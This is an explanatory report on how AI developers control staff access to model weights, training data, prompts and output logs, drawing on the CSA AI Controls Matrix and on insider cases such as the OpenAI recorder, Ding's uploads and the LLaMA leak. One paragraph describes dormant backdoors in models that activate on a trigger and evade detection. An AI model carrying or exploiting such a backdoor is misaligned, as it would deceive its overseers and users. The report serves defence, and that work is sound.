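# Secure handling of model weights, training data and output logs by staff with privileged access

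## What counts as an AI artifact, and who has privileged access to it?

Secure handling of model weights, training data and output logs is the part of information security that governs what an AI developer's own staff may do with these files. Unlike hackers, engineers, researchers, reviewers and contractors don't have to break in to reach them, because their jobs give them logins. So a developer has to decide who may access which files, teach those people how to handle them, and check how they behaved. The most direct public statement of these duties is the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), or AICM, an industry catalogue of safeguards.

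### Four kinds of artifact

An AI artifact is a file or record that people produce or use when building an AI model. Most questions about staff access concern weights, training data, prompts and output logs. These differ a lot in size, and in whether the main worry is that someone will copy, read or alter them.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. They are stored as large binary files. Developers also save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights partway through training. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model, so it needs much the same care. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, put the weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) in the terabytes. At two bytes per number, a common format, a model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and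 a one-gigabit connection could transfer it in about four and a half hours. RAND counted the size as a help to the defender because large transfers are easier to notice, but this helps only if somebody is watching for them.

Weights are special because someone with a full copy can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The person would still need the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into) and computing power to run it. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The developer cannot monitor or restrict how the copy is used. Someone with write access can also alter the weights and change how a released model behaves.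 Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors should therefore verify that a provider cryptographically signs its weights and checkpoints so that later changes can be detected, tracks their versions, and validates them before deployment.

Training data is the text, images, code and human-written examples from which a model learns, stored mostly in ordinary files that a person can open and read. RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes, and noted that developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. A thief therefore gains little by copying a scrape of the public web. The sensitive portion is smaller and consists of customers' records, licensed collections, and the examples that staff wrote to shape the model's behaviour. Reading it may expose personal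 data or trade secrets. Altering it is worse because of data poisoning, in which someone inserts corrupted examples so that the model learns something its developer never intended. Poisoning doesn't require copying any data out, so an alarm on large outgoing transfers would miss it. The Cloud Security Alliance lists strict limits on who may modify or insert training data among its defences.

A prompt is the text that a model receives as input. Users write most prompts, but developers write some, including test questions and the standing instructions (the "system prompt") that accompany every conversation in a product. A thousand words of English is about six kilobytes, small enough to photograph from a screen. Users' prompts can contain medical histories, contracts or unreleased source code, so just reading them can do harm. System prompts carry a different risk, because a person who edits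 one can change a product's behaviour for all its users without changing the weights.

An output log is a record of the requests a model received and the answers it produced, in ordinary use or during evaluation. One exchange takes up only a few kilobytes, but a billion exchanges at five kilobytes each would fill five terabytes. Logs from ordinary use contain whatever users typed, and logs from evaluation may contain dangerous instructions that the model produced before its developer added safeguards. A rival could use a large enough collection of answers to train an imitation of the model. Someone who deletes or edits entries can hide misuse or make a failed safety test look like a pass.

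Output logs are easy to confuse with audit logs, which record who opened or changed a file. Audit logs can also leak, and *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1* (Skoutaris, 2025) describes a new safeguard against sensitive data appearing in them.

Some of what a developer wants to protect is not an artifact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can isolate on secured servers, with the techniques and design know-how that sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Rules for weights can rely much more heavily on technical barriers, because two terabytes of weights can't leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, as know-how can.

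### The people with access

Privileged access is permission to read, copy or change artifacts that most staff cannot reach. Who has it varies between companies, but the usual division of labour looks like this:

| Staff | What they usually touch | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineers | Training data | They collect, clean and load it |
| Researchers | Weights, checkpoints, training data, evaluation logs | They train models and study the results |
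| Infrastructure engineers | Weights and checkpoints, as files | They store them, move them and put them into service |
| Model evaluators | Test prompts and output logs | They look for dangerous or faulty behaviour |
| Trust and safety reviewers | Users' prompts and output logs | They investigate misuse |
| Labelling contractors | Samples of training data, prompts and answers | They rate answers and write examples |
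| Administrators | Potentially anything on the systems they run | They manage accounts, permissions and backups |

Administrators rarely need to look inside an artifact, but their permissions may let them open all of them. Researchers can also have more access than they need, though the mismatch is smaller. Most of them use models constantly, but RAND observed that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full files. A researcher can send questions to a model through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights.

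The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) applies this principle in detail. Developers should have access only to the model components they are working on, development privileges should expire, and people who only need to see the state of a deployment should get a role that cannot modify it. The guidelines also include service accounts, API keys (the credentials that programs use) and AI identities in the inventory of who has access, which a list of employees would miss. Each system or AI account should have a designated owner.

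### Careless, coerced and malicious insiders

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner who has legitimate access. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the term slightly more broadly, as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Under that definition, a researcher who has resigned is still an insider, which seems right for a field where much of the value lies in what people know.

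Careless insiders mean no harm. CISA separates negligence, where a person knows the policy and ignores it, from accidents, where a person makes a mistake. It counts losing a portable drive full of sensitive files as negligence, and mistyping an email address and sending a confidential document to a competitor as an accident. Malicious insiders act on purpose, for gain or out of a grievance, and sometimes work with an outsider who recruited them.

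A coerced insider copies the file because someone has threatened them or their family. CISA has no separate category for coerced insiders, but they are worth distinguishing because the remedies differ. Training may well stop a careless evaluator from pasting logs into the wrong chat window, and it can tell a coerced one whom to call, but it will do little to stop a determined thief. To guard against thieves and coerced employees who are too frightened to call anyone, a developer needs limits that work regardless of intent, such as separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone.

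Deciding how much weight to give each type involves some guesswork. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who rated human intelligence operations as highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries, though these experts were considering know-how rather than weights. The report also treats inadvertent sharing by employees as a major risk. Official advice keeps changing too. A September 2026 revision added guidance on AI and on hybrid and remote work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

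### Controls, and where the AI Controls Matrix came from

A control is a stated safeguard that an organisation commits to operate and an auditor can test. For example, "Access to production weights expires after 30 days unless a manager renews it" is a control because an auditor can check the access records for logins made more than 30 days after access was last granted or renewed. A statement such as "We take the security of our weights seriously" doesn't qualify, since nothing could show it to be false.

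The AICM builds on an older catalogue, the Cloud Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance introduced in 2010 for companies that sell or rent computing over the internet. The current edition, *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), has 207 controls in 17 domains, or subject areas, such as identity management and human resources. The AICM first appeared on 9 July 2025 with 243 controls in 18 domains. Version 1.1 followed in June 2026 and has 247 controls, still in 18 domains (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). The AICM includes every control in the cloud matrix, so about 40 of its controls have no cloud counterpart.

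The eighteenth domain is Model Security, with 13 controls covering topics such as poisoning and the protection of weights. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* wrongly lists this domain among the changes in version 1.1. Bregkou dates it to version 1.0, and Catteddu's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (2025) named it at the launch. The catalogue is still growing. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) describes an annex with pilot assessments planned for the first half of 2027.

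Each control in the matrix has a short specification, a sentence or two that an organisation commits to, and separate guidelines for implementing and auditing it. The matrix also classifies each control by type, owner, technology layer, stage of the model's life and threat. The nine threat categories include model theft, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive data.

Ownership depends on an organisation's place in the supply chain, and the matrix recognises five roles:

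- A model provider develops, trains and distributes models.
- An orchestrated service provider runs the platforms that connect models to a business's other systems.
- An application provider builds products on top of models.
- A cloud service provider supplies the underlying computing.
- An AI customer uses the result.

One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a developer that trains a model and also sells a chatbot is both a model provider and an application provider. The model provider is mainly responsible for weights and training data, so the guidelines for model providers matter most for staff with privileged access.

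### What HRS-12 requires, and the chain around it

HRS-12, "Personal and Sensitive Data Awareness and Training", is the twelfth control in the human resources domain. It requires an organisation to give suitable security awareness training to employees who have access to sensitive organisational or personal data, and to keep them up to date on the procedures and policies relevant to their jobs. The neighbouring control, HRS-11, covers awareness training for all employees, while HRS-12 applies to those whose access lets them do more damage.

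That specification contains nothing unique to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing CCM* (2025) lists 13 human resources controls for cloud companies, and the twelfth has the same title. The AI matrix extends the domain to 15 by adding controls on AI competency training and acceptable use of AI. The Cloud Security Alliance connects HRS-12 to weights and logs in its guidance for model providers, which gives training datasets, model weights, prompts and outputs as examples of sensitive model data. The specification also mentions only employees, but in its guidance the Cloud Security Alliance tells implementers to train both employees and contractors when they join and every year after that.

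Training is one step in a sequence, and the other steps sit in other controls. Take a model evaluator who joins a team testing whether a new model will help someone make a chemical weapon. Before anything else the provider screens the evaluator's background (HRS-01) and obtains a signed employment agreement (HRS-07). The steps that follow form a chain:

1. The provider defines the role. This evaluator may write test prompts and read the output logs of one model, and may not touch its weights. A table of such entries for every role is an access-role mapping.
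2. The evaluator completes training that fits the role, which here means handling logs that may contain hazardous instructions.
3. The provider grants the access in the table and no more, preferably with an end date.
4. The provider checks conduct. The clean desk control, HRS-03, forbids leaving confidential outputs visible in an unattended workspace. At least once a year an access review establishes whether the evaluator still needs the logs, and an auditor later tests whether all of this happened.

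Each step depends on the one before it. If the role hasn't been defined, no one can tell which training is relevant to it, and a reviewer has no standard for judging whether the evaluator's access is excessive.

HRS-07 requires employees to sign their agreement before they receive access, but HRS-12 does not explicitly require them to complete training first. That order appears only in an example in the auditing guidelines, where machine learning engineers finish a course on secure data handling before they can open model artifacts. A provider could therefore give new staff their logins, train them a month later, and argue that it had met the letter of the specification. To close that gap, the provider has to make its access system block staff who have not completed the training.

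## How have people with legitimate access exposed or taken these materials?

In most of the well-known cases, insiders took or exposed documents, source code and conversations rather than model weights. Complete weights have leaked too, but in the two most prominent leaks the developer had already sent copies to people outside the company. Some of the largest exposures were accidents. In the most recent prosecution, which is still before the courts, an engineer is accused of targeting spoken conversations.

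### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September, in a USB port on the back of a television. It was hidden in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, where meetings often dealt with proprietary research, product plans and government business.

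Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer told the BBC that the allegations "appear wholly out of character for him", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays the complaint and press coverage of it.

Much of Alfozan's alleged preparation involved querying software. Bot Mutiny reports that between 17 August and 16 September he allegedly asked a workplace productivity tool where OpenAI usually met external partners and which meetings a particular room had that day. Prosecutors also cite prompts about building and hiding a recorder, entered through a chatbot account associated with his wife. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by AsiaOne,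 describes a further allegation from a court filing. Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials would probably attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

If the allegations are true, an engineer with no right to enter the room could still get in, and staff software answered his questions about executives' meetings he had no part in. The room also had no camera when the recorder was placed there, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September. After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. Record-keeping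 worked better than access control, since prosecutors could quote and date his alleged questions. By late November, OpenAI had private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November Tse granted him release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan was to pay half the bond and three friends were to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Tse said, "There is no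 spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors objected that the defence was treating their investigation as complete when it isn't. So far, the case against Alfozan concerns a recorder, and he has not been charged with stealing trade secrets or spying for a government. OpenAI, which fired him, said in October that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. How reassuring that is depends on how likely OpenAI's monitoring was to detect such access or removal.

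### What OpenAI's staff could already read

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the recorder didn't surprise them, but they complained about how much any employee could read without one. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that staff had raised security concerns with its leaders and board, in some cases before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Slack, a messaging service.

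The repository's size used to offer some protection, because a curious employee could spend weeks in it without finding anything useful. AI agents can now do that reading. A developer that granted broad access in 2022 because nobody could make much use of it is now more exposed, even though its permissions are the same.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain all of its code, critical details of its models, or their weights. Both accounts can be true, because Reuters' sources were talking about code and documents, and partly about past practice. One of them agreed with OpenAI that it has since restricted access to sensitive work. But OpenAI did not say how many employees can still read the sensitive work that isn't in the separate repositories.

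The investigation describes exposure and does not identify anyone who used this access to steal. OpenAI seems to have lacked a mapping of roles to access rights that covered code and research notes as well as weights. It appears to take the problem seriously now, since one source said that a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Will DePue, a researcher who left that April, was less hopeful and wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Zafar, citing The Information, reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that OpenAI has also fired members of its insider risk team, whose job was to keep details such as weights from leaving the company.

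### The Google engineer who copied chip designs

Linwei Ding, a former software engineer at Google, was found guilty of economic espionage after using his work access to take confidential material. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. Meanwhile, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer at one Chinese company and founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

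According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023 and questioned him. He said he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. A few weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. It searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads about nineteen months after they began. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

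Google's monitoring eventually worked, but too late to prevent the loss. This theft was also harder to detect than a theft of model weights would be, because it involved much less data. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes a page, two thousand pages come to 200 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the two terabytes that a trillion-weight model fills. An alarm sensitive enough to catch 200 megabytes spread over a year would also go off for a lot of ordinary work.

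The legal outcome has changed several times:

- In March 2024 prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, as Tucker reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). They later raised this to seven, and added seven counts of economic espionage.
- At trial his lawyer told jurors, "You can be a bad employee", and that this "is not a crime", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).
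- On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The trade secret convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).
- On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison, minus one day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).
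- Ding is appealing. The State Department has meanwhile sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding no longer stands convicted of economic espionage, though accounts written before August 2026 say he does. The remaining verdict is consistent with him trying to start a company with his employer's designs. In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). That should worry employers more than it reassures them, because even a feeble theft went unnoticed for a year and a half at a company with far more security staff than most.

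### Staff leaving for competitors

Ding's last download came just before he resigned, and other developers have alleged similar timing in civil lawsuits. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal system shortly before leaving, and said it discovered this by reviewing logs from its security software. A month later Scale AI, which supplies human-labelled training data, sued a former employee and his new employer, Mercor. Scale alleged that he had moved more than a hundred confidential documents, some about customers, to a personal online drive.

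These are one side's claims, and a company suing a competitor has reasons to make a download sound sinister. Still, the alleged sequence is consistent. A person with valid access accepts another job and copies files before leaving, and the company learns of it from its logs afterwards. The logs helped the company sue but didn't prevent the copying. Narrowing access as soon as someone gives notice would prevent some of this copying, but not by people who copy files before they resign.

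### Weights that leaked from outside the company

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone publicly posted a link to the complete weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. The largest model had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which an ordinary home computer could store. Meta's terms prohibited sharing the files, but each approved researcher had a full copy and could share it anyway.

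A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in a similar way. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and people who tried it noticed that it closely resembled Mistral's own. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an old model, and Mensch said it carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a developer trace a file's source.

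A watermark may identify a leaker, but neither company could get its weights back. Both had given full copies to people whose computers they didn't control, and had to rely on those people not to share the files. Neither company had limited copying, for example by letting outsiders query the model without holding its files. Neither leaker seems to have wanted money, so better pay or the threat of espionage charges would probably have made little difference.

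### Changes made from the inside

Some insiders altered an artifact instead of copying it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said someone had bypassed its code review process and changed the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation. The answers were so strange that users noticed the problem before xAI announced anything. The company promised to publish its system prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot around the clock. It didn't name the person or explain the motive.

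In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fired an intern for maliciously interfering with training jobs on a research project, and later sued for damages. It denied online rumours of enormous losses and said that its commercial models were unaffected. The intern's permissions were apparently enough to disrupt other people's training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege.

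### Carelessness, and access through vendors

Several of the biggest exposures were accidental. In September 2023 Wiz, a cloud security company, reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link intended to share some training material. The link gave access to their entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. It also let visitors change or delete files, so an outsider could have tampered with the models stored there. The link had been public for almost three years when Wiz reported it, and Microsoft disabled it within two days. A read-only link limited to one folder, with a short expiry date, would have prevented all of this.

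In January 2025, Wiz found a comparable mistake with output logs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. It is not publicly known whether anyone else had read the chats by then.

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI was running projects for Meta, Google and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential, and some listed contractors' email addresses alongside notes on their performance. Sharing by link let contractors start work quickly because nobody had to grant each of them access, but it also meant Scale couldn't tell who had read the documents. Scale then turned off public sharing.

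In 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours, and OpenAI's coding product briefly offered some customers unreleased models in a menu, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. Neither mistake exposed weights, but three hours was long enough for someone to copy Anthropic's half a million lines of exposed code.

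Using vendors gives even more people access. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had released only to selected organisations. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly got in by using that person's access and guessing where the model was hosted. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still end their access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

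### The cases by artifact and motive

| Material | Deliberate | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | LLaMA (motive unknown); Mistral (enthusiasm) | Microsoft's storage link exposed stored models to tampering |
| Training data and training runs | ByteDance (malicious, according to the company) | Scale AI's project documents |
| Prompts | Grok (motive undisclosed) | DeepSeek's database |
| Output logs | No well-known case | DeepSeek's database |
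| Code, designs and conversations | Google (personal gain); xAI and Scale AI lawsuits (alleged gain); OpenAI recorder (alleged, purpose unknown) | Anthropic's source code |
| Use of an unreleased model | Mythos Preview (reportedly curiosity) | OpenAI's menu |

People who wanted to profit mostly took documents and code. This makes sense for someone starting a company or changing jobs, because they can rewrite a design and pass it off as their own, while stolen weights are easier to recognise and expensive to run at scale. Logs and prompts mostly leaked through carelessness, and these leaks largely harmed users who did not know they were at risk.

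The table includes no cases of coercion. But according to Constantin, Anthropic warned in a stock market filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join, and that it expects more applicants "seeking employment under false identities". Coerced employees and the people threatening them both have strong reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that coercion is rare.

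### Undetected and unreported cases

Cases become public when someone is caught, and many of these people were easy to catch. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers posted the files for anyone to download, and Ding gave a talk about his startup. A developer would have no reason to investigate an employee who quietly copied weights for a foreign government. Theft of weights could therefore appear rare because the barriers around them work or because competent thieves go unnoticed, and we can't tell which from the known cases alone.

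Companies also keep quiet about incidents they discover. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed its technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the company told its employees and board that April but not the public, reasoning that no customer or partner data had been stolen and that the hacker seemed to have no government ties. The public learned of it from The New York Times the following year. The hacker was an outsider, but a company has at least as much reason to stay silent about incidents involving its own staff.

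Sabotage is probably the hardest to detect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes backdoors that stay dormant in normal testing and activate only when a particular trigger appears. Searching the weights for statistical anomalies works much less well on large, complex models than on small ones. The researchers also found no way to be certain that a repaired model is free of backdoors. People noticed Grok's altered prompt within hours because it affected ordinary conversations, but a careful saboteur would choose a trigger that no ordinary user would type.

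Nobody can calculate an incident rate from cases like these, because both the number of incidents and the number of people with access are unknown. Ten public cases would imply about 20 in total if half of all incidents came to light, and 200 if only one in twenty did. Discovery can also be slow. Google took about nineteen months to discover Ding's first uploads, so someone who began copying files in the summer of 2025 might still have a job and a valid login.

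## How are staff roles mapped to access, and how is the map enforced?

A table that maps staff roles to access offers protection only if storage systems, training clusters and search tools block requests that fall outside it, and if someone removes people's old access when their jobs change. Removing old access is easy to neglect because hardly anyone complains about having too much.

### Users, roles and permissions

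Most maps follow a model known as role-based access control, which computer scientists formalised in the 1990s. It has three sets: users (U), roles (R) and permissions (P). A permission is an action paired with an object, such as "read the evaluation logs of model A". Two relations connect the sets. The user assignment, UA, contains a pair (u, r) for every user u who holds role r. The permission assignment, PA, contains a pair (p, r) for every permission p that comes with role r. A user's permissions are then:

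perms(u) = all p for which some role r has (u, r) in UA and (p, r) in PA

Staff get access to files only through their roles, which keeps the number of decisions manageable. If a developer with 500 staff and 60 permissions assigned permissions to each person directly, it would have 30,000 combinations to consider. With seven roles, it decides on 420 combinations of role and permission once, then chooses a role for each employee.

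This basic model takes no account of time or reasons, and access to AI artifacts should depend on both. A developer can store each user assignment as a record with an approver, an expiry date and a purpose. Its systems then allow a request only if the role carries the permission and all of these conditions hold:

- The user has completed the role's training within the past year.
- A named person who is responsible for the artifact, and who isn't the user, approved the assignment.
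- The assignment has not expired.
- The record states what the user needs the access for.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends something close to each of these: training under HRS-12, approval and time limits under IAM-10, and logging the purpose of access under IAM-05. (IAM is the AICM's identity and access management domain.) Software can check the dates, the approver's name and whether the purpose field is filled in, but not whether the stated purpose is true. The field is still useful afterwards, because a reviewer who sees "fix duplicate records" next to an export of 40,000 conversations can question the mismatch.

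Separation of duties adds a list, C, of pairs of permissions. If C contains the pair (p, q), no user's perms(u) may include both p and q. Textbook versions usually list conflicting roles instead. Listing permissions is safer because someone could create a role that introduces a forbidden combination and forget to update a list of roles.

### A map for seven roles

Here is an invented map for a developer that sells access to one model while training the next. "Production" means the model customers use.

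| Role | Weights | Raw training data | Users' prompts | Output logs | Evaluation sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | None | Read and change | None | None | None |
| Researcher | Train and query experimental models | Read samples, for 30 days at a time | None | Read logs of own experiments | See scores only |
| Infrastructure engineer | Move and deploy encrypted production files | None | None | None | None |
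| Model evaluator | Query models, no access to files | None | None | Read evaluation logs | Read and change |
| Trust and safety reviewer | None | None | Read flagged conversations | Read flagged conversations | None |
| Labelling contractor | None | None | Read assigned items, without names | Read assigned items, without names | None |
| Administrator | Manage permissions, not open files | Same | Same | Same | Same |

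The last column limits access to evaluation sets, the collections of questions that a developer uses to measure a model. If data engineers or researchers could read the questions, some might end up in the training data, and the model would then score well because it had already seen the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance asks model providers to separate preparing training data from evaluating models, which serves the same purpose.

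The limits in the administrator row are the hardest to enforce. An administrator who can change permissions can grant themselves any of them, so the rule against opening files has little effect unless the files are encrypted and somebody else controls the keys. The permission to edit the map is probably the most valuable one. The Cloud Security Alliance advises that no single person should request, approve and apply the same privilege, and that providers should regularly recheck who can grant privileged access.

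The table is also too coarse to use as is. An evaluator on one project has no reason to read another project's logs. Creating a separate version of each role for every project would turn seven roles into 140 at a company with 20 projects, and nobody would review 140 roles carefully. Keeping seven roles and attaching a project to each assignment is easier, so that Ana is "model evaluator, project 12". Access then depends on attributes (project, dates, training) as well as role, which makes the system a hybrid of role-based and attribute-based control. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts either approach.

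### The AICM's access controls

The AICM has ten main controls for mapping staff roles to access and enforcing that map. The right-hand column shows selected guidance for model providers.

| Control | What the provider must do | What the guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| IAM-03, identity inventory | List all identities, review the list and monitor their access | Distinguish people, service accounts and AI agents |
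| IAM-04, separation of duties | Apply the principle when granting access | Separate access to training data from access to trained weights |
| IAM-05, least privilege | Apply the principle when granting access | Use temporary grants that expire automatically |
| IAM-06, provisioning | Authorise, record and communicate changes of access | Keep a matrix of roles against stages of the model's life |
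| IAM-07, changes and revocation | Remove or modify access in a timely manner | Cut off people who leave or change projects immediately |
| IAM-08, access review | Recheck access at least once a year | Compare people's access with project timelines |
| IAM-09, segregation of privileged roles | Separate powerful roles from each other | Stop one person from training, validating and deploying a model without independent oversight |
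| IAM-10, management of privileged roles | Grant powerful roles for limited periods and stop people accumulating them | Require the data owner's approval for access to training data |
| IAM-15, authorisation | Verify that access to data and functions is authorised | Alert security staff when someone changes a high-risk role |
| IAM-16, need to know | Define who needs which information | Classify each model according to the data it learned from |

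Little of this is specific to AI, so developers can hire people who already know how to do most of it. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* matches an earlier version of these controls to an older, general-purpose set, in which IAM-07 corresponds to controls on terminating and transferring personnel, and IAM-04 and IAM-09 both correspond to one on separation of duties. IAM-16 has more to do with AI. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so one trained on secret documents may need the same restrictions as the documents. The Cloud Security Alliance also has auditors check under IAM-16 that policies limit access to a model's design, architecture blueprints and hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose for a training run), which extends the map to some of the know-how that rules for weights don't cover.

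The binding text is often looser than the guidance. IAM-07 requires only "timely" removal of access, so a provider that took two weeks to cut off a departing engineer could argue that it had complied. A developer that wants prompt removal should set its own deadlines in the policy, such as one hour for leavers and one day for people who change teams.

Each storage system enforces the map when it receives a request. It identifies the user, looks up their assignment and its conditions, and refuses anything the map doesn't allow. Access to weights may also require a second person's authorisation. Enforcement is difficult at a large developer because it has dozens of such systems, each with its own list of permissions, and people also gain access indirectly. An engineer whose group belongs to another group may inherit permissions that nobody meant to give. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore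 wants inventories to include nested groups and indirect access paths.

A practical way to find these routes is to export everyone's actual permissions each week and subtract the ones the map allows. Anything left over is either a mistake in the systems or a gap in the map, and someone should find out which. Comparing the permissions people hold with the ones they use is also worthwhile. If 30 researchers can read a dataset and only two have opened it in six months, the role is probably too broad.

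### Joining, changing teams and leaving

Security staff call this the joiner-mover-leaver procedure. Suppose an engineer named Ruth joins the data team in January. The personnel system creates her identity, her manager requests the data engineer role, and the owner of the training data approves it for 90 days. The role becomes active once she finishes her training. In April her manager renews the role.

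In June Ruth moves to the infrastructure team, which puts finished models into service. Her new manager requests the infrastructure role, and the owner of the weights approves it. Nobody asks to remove her data role, because her new manager doesn't know what access she already had and her old team wants her to answer questions for a few weeks. Each approval was reasonable on its own, but Ruth could now insert poisoned examples into the training data and deploy the resulting model herself.

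A system that examines only the role Ruth is requesting would miss this. The system has to check her old and new permissions together against the list of forbidden pairs before it activates the new role. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends restricting conflicting roles at this point, and using updates in the personnel system to trigger the removal of old access. The simplest policy is to treat a transfer as a departure followed by a new hire, so that all her access ends on the transfer date and Ruth starts again with only the infrastructure role. If her old team needs her help, she can look at the data on a colleague's screen.

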